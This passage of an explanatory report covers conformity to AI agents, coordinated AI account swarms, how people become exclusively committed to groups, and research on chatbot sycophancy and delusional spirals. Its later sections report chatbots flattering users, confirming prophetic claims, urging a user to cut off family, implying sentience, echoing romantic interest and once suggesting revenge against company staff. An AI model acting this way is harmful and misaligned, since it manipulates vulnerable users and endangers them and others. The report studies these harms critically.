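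Agreement arose when the programs happened to give the same answer, rather than through random assignment. The programs probably agreed more often on clear-cut cases, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves. A better test would randomly show people either the unanimous panel or the same panel with one adviser's answer changed.

Giving the three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style did not change how much people relied on them. This test involved a further 88 people, too few to rule out a modest effect.

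Lee and Lee randomly assigned 127 participants to groups that differed in how much the AI agents agreed with them. Each person discussed one factual statement, such as whether koalas are bears, and one matter of opinion, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In the first condition, all three agents opposed the person. In the second, one opposed them throughout while two agreed. In the third, one opposed them at first and the others changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. The table shows the statistical model's estimates of average change over the four rounds, on a 100-point scale. A minus sign means that people moved further towards their own side.

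| Agents' positions | Facts: distance moved in either direction | Facts: net move towards opposition | Opinions: distance moved in either direction | Opinions: net move towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three oppose | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| One opposes | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Opposition spreads | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

The study's main result is that people's answers to factual questions moved furthest when all the agents opposed them. But this measure counts movement in both directions. Some people moved towards the agents and others became surer of their original answer, so the net movement was no larger than with a single dissenter. The unanimous agents also made more opposing arguments than one dissenter could, which might explain the extra movement.

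The study provides little evidence about the effect of spreading opposition. In the first two rounds, the spreading-opposition condition was identical to the one with a steady dissenter. Yet after one round, people had moved an estimated 12 points towards the dissenter in one condition and only 1 point in the other. That gap must be due to chance, and it is about as large as the gap in the final averages.

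Lee and Lee's short workshop paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), states that a majority inflates people's confidence. The full results don't support this, because confidence rose on factual questions but not reliably more with a unanimous majority than with the other arrangements.

All these samples are small for comparing one group of agents with another. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference on a 100-point scale needs about 220 people per group, if the spread left after accounting for people's first answers is 15 points, as in the earlier worked example. Song and colleagues had about 31 per group, and Lee and Lee had 41 to 43.

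### Robots

Experiments with physical robots have also produced mixed results. Lee and Lee report in their review that robots acting in unison can increase pressure on people without always making them conform. People seem to see robots as a group only when there are at least three, and they conform more when they trust the robots.

The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. According to Tsuchiya and Baba's review, people are less likely to follow robots than humans on simple visual judgements like Asch's, where they can trust their own eyes. They follow robots more on uncertain questions, such as what emotion someone is feeling. This suggests that people copy robots mainly for information and feel less need to be accepted by them. However, robots that look or behave more like humans can create some of that need.

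### Facts and opinions

Agreement among machines seems to matter more on factual questions than on questions of taste or values. In Lee and Lee's experiment, answers moved an average of 24 points on facts and 11 on opinions. The number of opposing agents did not detectably change how far people moved on opinions. About 46% of people who faced unanimous opposition changed sides at least once on the factual question, compared with 12% on the opinion question. Many participants probably had no firm view about koalas, so any adviser might have moved them.

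The results for opinions are less consistent. Song and colleagues found that three agents had more influence than one on social issues, and that people felt more pressure to agree but did not report learning more from the group. They conclude that people see AI agents as repeating a single source, so agreement adds pressure but not evidence. But on questions with right answers, some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants said that a majority of AIs seemed more likely to be correct. People may treat agreement between machines as evidence only when they think a question has a right answer. In the UK experiments on political issues, a single chatbot was no more persuasive when it said that other people agreed with it, which fits this explanation.

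Human groups, by contrast, strongly influenced opinions in the Swiss experiment. But those participants spoke in front of five other people, while Lee and Lee's participants moved a slider on a screen, so the difference might come from having an audience rather than from humans being more influential than machines. An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same arguments and randomly varying whether the group appears to be human and whether its members can see the participant's answer.

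### Synthetic consensus

In most of these experiments, participants knew the agents were machines. If the agents pretended to be people, their agreement would look like the views of separate people with separate experiences. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement produced by machine accounts under common control. The 22 researchers and public figures published their policy article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, in *Science* in January.

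Groups of AI-run accounts could keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal, vary what they write and respond to events with little human supervision. They could make a claim appear popular in many separate communities at once. Readers would then adjust their own opinions to match what their peers seem to think, and some would repeat the claim alongside the AI-run accounts.

Bayes' rule shows why this would be worse than hearing from five copies of an honest chatbot. An honest chatbot is more likely to make a claim if it is true, so the claim deserves some weight, but the five copies should count as one source. Accounts under common control will make the claim whether or not it is true, so their likelihood ratio is 1. An undecided reader who mistakes five of them for independent people who are each right two times in three will end up 97% confident, when the posts give no reason to move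 from 50%.

Evidence supports several parts of the warning. AI can write persuasive text cheaply, and it has changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments. Schroeder and colleagues also point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and to a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training text. In this section's experiments, people also gave up correct answers more often when AI advisers were unanimous.

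The remaining claims by Schroeder and colleagues are forecasts. They expect that one operator could run thousands of accounts that learn from readers' reactions, gradually change a community's norms and weaken trust in courts and elections. They say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and how they make money. Growing scepticism about unverified posts could also limit the damage.

A panel of five in a laboratory is very different from thousands of accounts on a public forum. The laboratory results could understate the danger, because people can discount agents they know to be AI. They could also overstate it, because a public forum usually contains some real dissent, and even one dissenter makes a panel less influential. Researchers can't easily settle this by running secret accounts on a real forum. Lee and Lee mention a team that tried this on Reddit and withdrew its study after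 a public backlash.

### Detecting coordinated agreement

Within a single product, dependence between agents is fairly simple to detect because the operator knows which agents share a model, memory or set of documents. In their workshop paper, Lee and Lee suggest showing users this information and marking where several agents rely on the same evidence. Nobody has tested whether such labels make people give less weight to agents that are copies of each other. An evaluator could test this by telling a random subset of participants that the five agents are one model, then measuring whether they change their beliefs less than the other participants do.

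On a public platform, investigators have to infer common control from behaviour. They look for accounts that are more alike than independent people would be, for example in when they post and what they share. Because they are looking for coordination, they don't have to judge whether each post is true, and they can catch a campaign that uses only accurate statements.

AI makes this kind of detection harder. Older automated accounts often posted identical text at the same moment, but newer ones can vary the wording and timing. Genuine campaigners also coordinate, and thousands of real people may post about the same event within minutes. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect an arms race, in which detection makes manipulation more difficult without ending it. They recommend continuous monitoring with public audits, and testing detectors on simulated networks where researchers know which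 accounts are fake.

Even a good detector will wrongly flag many real people if coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of genuine accounts. It will flag 900 coordinated accounts and 1,980 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts will be genuine. Investigators would need further evidence, such as shared ownership or payment records, before treating a flagged account as part of a campaign.

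## How people come to commit themselves to one group or idea

People with an exclusive commitment to one group or idea may have given up friends, savings or a career for it, while people who go along with a crowd can usually change their minds the next day without losing anything. Researchers have several explanations of how people become this committed, most of them based on small religious groups. They disagree about whether a group changes its members or mainly attracts and keeps people who were already likely to be devoted.

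### Favouring one's own group

People need very little reason to favour their own group. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) showed this with boys who had no history of hostility and nothing to gain for themselves. According to Neeson's study guide, *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, one experiment involved 48 boys aged 14 and 15 from a Bristol school. The boys looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters told each boy that his taste had decided his group, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

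In one set of choices, a boy could give 7 points to a member of his own group and 1 to a member of the other, 13 to each, 19 to his own and 25 to the other, or amounts in between. A boy who cared only about how much his own group received would choose 19 and 25. Save My Exams' *Key Study* notes that many boys preferred to put their own group ahead, which often meant a smaller total for the two groups together.

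This slight favouritism doesn't explain why someone would give a group their salary or stop speaking to a sister over it. The boys gave away the experimenters' money, not their own, and the groups meant nothing once the session ended. Some boys may have favoured their own group only because they expected its members to do the same for them. According to Otten (2016), psychologists still use the method, which inspired social identity theory, the view that people draw part of their self-image from their groups.

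### Friendship before belief

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) studied conversion by observing a small Californian group that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. They disguised the group's name, but it was the beginning of the Unification Church in America, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. They concluded that full conversion required seven conditions, each of which narrowed the pool of possible recruits.

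| Condition | Example from the group |
|---|---|
| Strong, lasting tension | A would-be inventor had failed at college twice |
| A habit of seeing problems in religious terms | Converts knew little about psychiatric or political explanations |
| A search for a new faith | One man went to two very different churches every Sunday |
| A turning point in life | A student had just failed his doctoral qualifying exams |
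| A bond with a member | A woman, her husband and his workmate joined through a chain of friends |
| Weak or absent outside ties | A German immigrant told his mother only months after he had accepted the doctrine |
| Daily contact with committed members | A woman moved into the group's housing and was fully dedicated within two months |

Without daily contact, people might say they believe the doctrine but do little about it. The woman in the last row held back for about 11 months before she moved in.

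In the religious group that Lofland and Stark studied, friendship often came before belief. One graduate student had already turned his life over to the group's missionary while he still saw flaws in her doctrine. Lofland and Stark describe conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Ties outside the group could also keep people from joining. A newly married student was close to joining but left in tears because his wife could not accept the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it.

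The model fits the 15 converts perfectly, but Lofland and Stark built it from those same people, so the fit doesn't test it. Converts also tell their life stories after they have converted, and may remember their old lives as more miserable and aimless than they were. McKinnon examines this problem in detail in *The sociology of conversion narratives*. Lofland and Stark say that many people probably endure worse tension than these converts did. According to Breschel, Lofland later maintained that the model was never meant for wider use. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe the record of such predictive models as limited.

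The condition about outside ties has better support, because another researcher tested workshop guests before anyone knew who would join. *Psychological induction into the large-group* describes a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After two days, 71% of the guests dropped out. Those who continued felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed, but most of them left later, and only 9% of all guests joined. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group than the late leavers did, but they believed no more firmly and felt no closer to the group. Questions about friends and family might therefore have identified the joiners when questions about belief would not.

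### Costly initiations

Commitment may also grow out of what people have already endured for a group or idea. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash, such as "I suffered to join this group" and "this group is boring". The person can't undo the suffering, so they may decide that the group is interesting after all.

In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills tested this with 63 college women who had volunteered to discuss the psychology of sex. A randomly chosen third read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud as an "embarrassment test", another third read much milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then heard a deliberately dull recording about sexual behaviour in animals, which they thought was a live conversation among their new group.

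The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Their total ratings averaged 195.3 after the severe test, 171.1 after the mild test and 166.7 with no test. The severe test therefore raised the total by about 24 points over the mild one, or 1.4 points per scale. The women were assigned at random, so the difference did not arise because keener women chose the severe test. But with 21 women in each group, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 4 to 45 points, so the true effect could be large or barely noticeable.

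Relief at passing the test might also have made the group seem better. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) changed the procedure to rule out such explanations, using electric shocks instead of embarrassing words, and again found that people who suffered more liked the group more. *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (Kamau, 2013) repeated the original experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of severity depended on whether they also received a reward.

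Real initiations give less support to the idea that suffering to join a group makes people more committed to it. *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), by Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas, followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's induction. The recruits repeatedly rated how harsh and how fun the process was and how close they felt to one another. Harshness was slightly associated with greater solidarity, but fun mattered far more, Cimino told The Daily Texan for *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022). This suggests that suffering is not the main thing that holds such a group together, but it doesn't refute dissonance theory, since recruits who enjoy their new group have little disappointment to explain away.

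### The failed prophecy of 1954

The most famous story about dissonance is among the least reliable evidence for it. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who claimed to receive messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted a flood on 21 December 1954 and said flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. When no saucer came, she announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The book claims that believers who had previously avoided publicity then began seeking converts, to reassure themselves that they had been right.

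*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophesied date. Its members had sent the prophecy to magazines, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the saved. The group broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

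The researchers had also interfered with the group. Riecken let its members treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out and begged a leading follower, Charles Laughead, to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and said his faith was restored, and Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Riecken had therefore prompted the reply from Laughead that sounds like evidence of dissonance.

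Kelly also cites studies of other groups whose predictions failed, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses. Their recruiting did not increase and sometimes fell. The historian Aaron Gulyas objects in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly focuses too much on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly replies that only continued belief in the specific prophecy would support the book. The two accounts are compatible, because the leaders stopped promoting the prediction but kept the wider belief that had made it plausible. An evaluator should therefore ask about both the specific claim and the wider belief, since someone can drop a failed claim and remain just as committed to its source.

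Dissonance theory does not depend on this one case. Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author defend it in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) by pointing to thousands of later experiments, but those are also disputed. In a 2024 replication across many laboratories, students who wrote essays against their own views shifted towards what they had written, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that students given more choice about writing would shift further, but they did not. Harmon-Jones objects that students in the low-choice group still felt fairly free to refuse, which would have hidden the effect of choice.

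### Sacrifice as a filter

Strict groups could have devoted members even if sacrifice never changed anyone's feelings. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) points out that many benefits of a religious group, such as lively services or help during illness, depend on how much everyone contributes, which tempts people to enjoy the benefits and do little. Leaders can't easily measure effort, but they can demand visible sacrifices, such as wearing unusual clothes or giving up alcohol.

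Suppose a group has 50 keen members who give it ten hours a week and 50 half-hearted members who give it two. The average is six hours. If each member gets one point of benefit for every hour of that average, each gets 6 points. The leaders then forbid outside friendships. Keen members have few, so they lose 2 points, but half-hearted members would lose 11. The half-hearted members leave, because even an average of ten hours would give them only 10 points. The keen members now get 10 − 2 = 8 points, which is more than before, although the ban doesn't directly benefit anyone. They may also give the group even more time, because they have less to do elsewhere.

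Oxford University Press (2013) describes a laboratory experiment without religion, ideology or social pressure. Participants could join groups that paid them less for money they kept in private accounts. People who tended to contribute little avoided these groups, while those who joined put more into the shared fund. A rule that costs members money can therefore produce cooperation among people with no cause in common. This also means we need not assume that devoted people are irrational. Iannaccone notes in *The Market for Martyrs* that studies have not found that mental illness causes religious self-sacrifice.

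Filtering and dissonance both predict that demanding groups will have devoted members. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the same people's feelings about the group before and after they make a sacrifice for it. If the sacrifice works only as a filter, the half-hearted will leave and the rest will like the group about as much as before. If dissonance is responsible, those who stay will like the group more than they did before.

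### Identity fusion

Some people are prepared to die for a group, which is hard to explain by self-interest. In 2009 the psychologist William Swann and colleagues proposed that such people experience identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with the group in which a threat to it feels like a threat to oneself. They keep their sense of being an individual, but feel personally responsible for the group and often think of its other members as family. Researchers measure fusion by asking people to choose among pictures in which a small circle for the self overlaps a large one for the group to different degrees. Strongly fused people choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one.

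Shared suffering may be one reason people commit themselves to a group. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011 and asked which group they felt most fused with. Among front-line fighters, 45% chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those in support roles. A single survey can't show whether combat created the bond or whether the men who already felt closest to their battalion volunteered for the front.

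People can also feel fused with a group without being committed to it exclusively. Most of the Libyans felt fused with their families as well as their battalions, and a parent who would die for a child can still take a doctor's advice. An evaluator who measures only the strength of a bond will miss whether it keeps the person from listening to other people and sources.

### Brainwashing and the guests who left

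In the 1950s many Americans feared that Chinese communists had found a way to force beliefs on almost anyone. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had gone through "thought reform" in prisons and revolutionary colleges. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Lifton describes eight features of such places. The authorities control all communication and stage events to seem spontaneous. They demand purity, extract confessions and treat their doctrine as beyond question. They reduce complicated matters to stock phrases, put doctrine above people's own experience, and claim the right to decide who deserves to exist.

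Lifton did not think these methods were irresistible, and few of the Westerners remained converted after their release. But the idea of brainwashing spread, and in the 1970s critics used it to explain why young people joined new religious movements. Most of those recruits were not prisoners, so the obvious way to test this explanation was to count how many left.

The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church in Britain for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker (2011) later wrote that it took about two years to get access on independent terms, including a complete membership list from which to choose people at random. Barker interviewed members, usually for eight hours or more, lived in their centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups.

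About 1,000 people attended an overnight workshop in 1979, and 90% of them had no further involvement. Some 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Attendees were already interested enough to come, so the share who joined among everyone recruiters approached must have been much smaller.

The figures rule out a technique that works on nearly everyone, but the workshops could still have had some influence. Critics of the church point out that 4% is a high rate for a commitment that could take over someone's whole life. They compare it with Billy Graham's Christian rallies, where only about 1% of the audience came forward and most of those went home to their jobs and families. Barker also had no comparable group of people who were never invited, so nobody knows how many of the joiners would have ended up in a similar movement anyway.

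Some researchers have since argued that brainwashing explains why members stay rather than why they join. Barker's figures count against a strong version of this claim too, because more than half of those who joined for over a week had left within two years. A weaker version is more plausible. Someone who has given up a home, a job and old friends may find it hard to leave, even if nobody deceived them when they joined.

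### Signs of exclusive commitment

What people say about their lives is a more useful sign of conversion than membership alone or the glazed look that people sometimes claim to see in converts' eyes, both of which Snow and Machalek (1983) warn are poor signs. According to VCU's summary of Snow's account, converts retell their past in the group's terms, explain everything by a single cause and take the group's doctrine as the one literal truth.

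A contented nun or a professional soldier may show some of the signs below, so an evaluator should look for several that appear together and grow stronger over time.

- The person drops friends and relatives who don't share the commitment, or hides it from them.
- The person gives up more and more time, money or opportunities, and may cite past sacrifices as a reason to continue.
- The person accepts only one source of truth and trusts outside experts only when they agree with it. Lofland and Stark's converts attributed even the weather to spirits.
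- The person expects punishment or rejection for expressing doubt, or treats it as a moral failing. Members of the same group called a convert's wavering an "attack of Satan".

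## Judging whether a chatbot can produce exclusive commitment

A chatbot can offer much of what draws people into a committed group, but it has few of the means groups use to keep them. Lofland and Stark's converts had usually made a friend in the group, saw committed members every day and had weak ties elsewhere. A chatbot is available at any hour, so a lonely person may spend more time with it than any missionary could spare.

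A chatbot can also give users a sense of mission. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. In some, Claude emphatically confirmed users' claims to be prophets, chosen ones or God, and the claims grew with each confirmation.

Chatbots sometimes encourage people to drop outside relationships. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

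A strict group can shun doubters, demand public sacrifices and drive out half-hearted members. A chatbot on its own can do none of this because it has no community behind it. If the user decides that the mission was nonsense, a chatbot that tends to agree will probably agree with that too. A user who leaves mainly loses the relationship with the chatbot, which can be a real loss but is usually smaller than losing a home, a job and every friend at once.

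Sharma and colleagues rate attachment to a chatbot on a scale that evaluators could use. At the mild level, the person enjoys a routine. At the moderate level, the chatbot has begun to replace other relationships ("you understand me better than anyone"). At the severe level, the person's identity depends on it ("I don't know who I am without you").

### A model of the delusional spiral

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate whatever the user says, comes partly from post-training, because people tend to rate replies that agree with them more highly. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

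Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could cause a delusional spiral, in which a person grows more confident in a false belief over a long series of validating conversations. Their model has an imaginary user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, so careless thinking can't explain any false belief the user comes to hold. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user is unsure whether they are. Each round of conversation has four steps.

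1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so seven times in ten, and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The bot looks up two pieces of evidence. Each points towards safety three times in five and towards danger two times in five.
3. An impartial bot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
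4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the bot is impartial.

Each reply therefore changes the odds by a factor of 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. A user who starts at 1 to 1 and hears one alarming reply moves to 1.5 to 1, or 60% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. They are now more likely to voice that fear, which makes a sycophantic bot more likely to confirm it. Five alarming replies in a row raise the odds to 1.5⁵ = 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Once the user has heard 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones, they pass 99%, the level Chandra and colleagues treat as catastrophic.

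The bot has no goal of turning anyone against vaccines. Small accidents in the early rounds determine which belief the loop reinforces. If the user happens to say early on that vaccines are safe, the loop makes them confident of the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Very few users became 99% sure of the falsehood with an impartial bot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A bot that made things up regardless of what the user had said also misled people, but less often. The difference shows that the loop adds to the harm done by the false statements themselves.

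The model is simple enough that the rates can be calculated directly from its settings. The table gives the share of users who would become 99% sure of the falsehood if the conversation had no time limit. A limit of 100 rounds slightly lowers some of the rates.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Bot may invent evidence | Bot may state only truths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
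| All | 50% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate, which they treat only as a rough guide, that 50–70% of leading models' replies were sycophantic. The rows for half and all bracket that range.

### Why truthful replies and warnings are not enough

Restricting the bot to true statements helps because it sometimes has nothing alarming to report. But it can still choose whichever of two pieces of evidence suits the user. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one piece supports this is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. An impartial bot would give an alarming reply only 40% of the time.

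While the user is undecided, the evidence still tends to move them back towards the truth. But if every reply is sycophantic, once they are about 71% confident in the falsehood, they voice it so often that the next reply is more likely to strengthen the belief than to weaken it. The same weakness appeared when GPT-4o had to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. This user did much better. If the bot agrees nearly every time, the user notices, gives its replies little weight and stays undecided. A bot that flatters only some of the time is harder to discount, because its honest replies are informative and the user can't tell which ones they are. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, warned users still became 99% sure of the falsehood significantly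 more often than with an impartial bot. Above 50%, they did so less often.

The two protections do not combine well. Warned users were worse off with a sycophantic bot that told only the truth than with one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen facts look more like honest reporting. The rates were low in both cases, but even a low rate among hundreds of millions of users means many people. Warnings may also work less well on real people than on ideal reasoners. Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, both began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

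The model shows that a person can spiral into delusion without being foolish, but not that real spirals happen this way. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and treats each reply as new evidence. The user also starts out giving the false idea a 50% chance, which is far too high for most delusions. Someone who gives an outlandish idea one chance in a thousand would at first voice it about once in a thousand rounds, and the bot would confirm the sensible view in nearly all the others. Something else has to make the idea seem plausible first, such as illness, lack of sleep, drugs or a chatbot that raises it unprompted.

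The model also contains nothing like love, sacrifice or withdrawal from other people, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. It describes how a belief grows, and a person can be 99% sure of something without giving up anything for it.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Several were found through a support group, and some were already known from press stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers drew up a list of 28 behaviours and had a language model label every message for them. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in 78% of a sample of 560, so percentages based on these labels are approximate.

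More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance, for instance by describing a remark as the seed of a multibillion-dollar invention. About a fifth implied that the chatbot was conscious or had feelings. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point and expressed friendship or romantic interest. Some devised rituals to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one session to the next, and worried that the company would erase it.

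These details resemble exclusive commitment more closely than anything in the persuasion experiments. They also suggest that attachment and false belief reinforce each other, because a person who thinks the chatbot is conscious has a reason to protect it and to trust what it says about itself. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient.

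Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. People who are already absorbed will both declare love and stay longer, so this difference doesn't establish that the declarations keep people talking. A developer could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning some users to a version of the chatbot that does not return romantic interest, then comparing how long they and other users stay.

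The biggest gap in Moore and colleagues' study is the lack of a comparison group. They kept only logs that showed signs of delusion and had none from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If those people's chatbots flattered them equally often, flattery alone could not explain who came to harm. Similarly, *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that evaluators need long conversations of the kind vulnerable people have, because ordinary chat datasets leave them out.

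### How common the problem is

The Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. This count shows that delusional spiralling happens but not how often, because the documented cases might be nearly all the cases in the world or a tiny fraction of them.

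Developers can do better because they have access to the conversations. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives similar estimates for ChatGPT, including one for heightened emotional attachment, a category meant to identify exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

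Hospital records offer a different view of the problem. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI among patients diagnosed with psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality, and found 28 whose chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. PsyPost reports that a Danish team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 38 for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

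| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations that could severely distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients with psychosis that chatbot use made worse | 0.013% |
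| Danish study | Psychiatric patients with possibly harmful chatbot use | 0.07% |

The rates are similar but measure different things, so they do not confirm one another. One person can have many conversations, so the Claude figure doesn't show what share of users are at risk. It also counts conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, whether or not they did. Signs that the user had actually taken on a distorted belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. That figure is probably too low, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out.

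The OpenAI percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to detect rare cases, and that small changes in method can greatly change the result. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

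By contrast, the hospital figures are likely to miss cases, because patients appear in them only if a member of staff asked or heard about their chatbot use and wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the Danish study, told Neuroscience News that it shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the rise in recorded cases comes from staff becoming more aware of chatbots, so the rise does not prove that harm is growing at the same rate.

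Nobody yet has a good estimate of how many people have formed an exclusive commitment to a chatbot. OpenAI's attachment figure comes closest, but it is better read as a sign that the share is small than as a measurement.

### Whether the chatbot was the cause

Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 Vanderbilt cases by the part the chatbot seemed to play. In 18 it had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, in six it had become the subject of the delusion, and in three it had set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. Cases where a chatbot sets off symptoms in a healthy person therefore seem to be uncommon even among those recorded.

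But 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly. People in the early stages of an illness may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them. Or staff may ask more about recent changes in a patient's life when the illness is new. It isn't possible to tell from the records which explanation is right, or how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

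Causation could also run the other way, because people who are becoming unwell may sleep less, see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more. In a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab website. But they may have used ChatGPT most because they were already lonely.

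Individual cases often have several causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose episode followed drug use. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. It may have made him harder to treat even though it did not make him ill, and that harm matters when designing safeguards.

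Lawsuits add detail but don't settle the question. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. According to OpenAI, a court has since coordinated a number of mental health cases into one proceeding in California. Lawyers select the strongest stories, and their allegations are not court findings. A trial might still produce useful evidence, because it can bring together complete chat logs, medical histories and testimony from relatives.

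Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford similarly plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, outside court (UCSF, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). If symptoms regularly worsened after a chatbot validated a delusion, and not before, the case for a causal role would be much stronger. Developers could provide even better evidence by releasing a less sycophantic model to a random subset of users first and comparing the rates of the warning signs they already track in each group.

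### Violent intent

The evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage violence is good, but it comes from few people. Moore and colleagues read every message their software had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82. In one case, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

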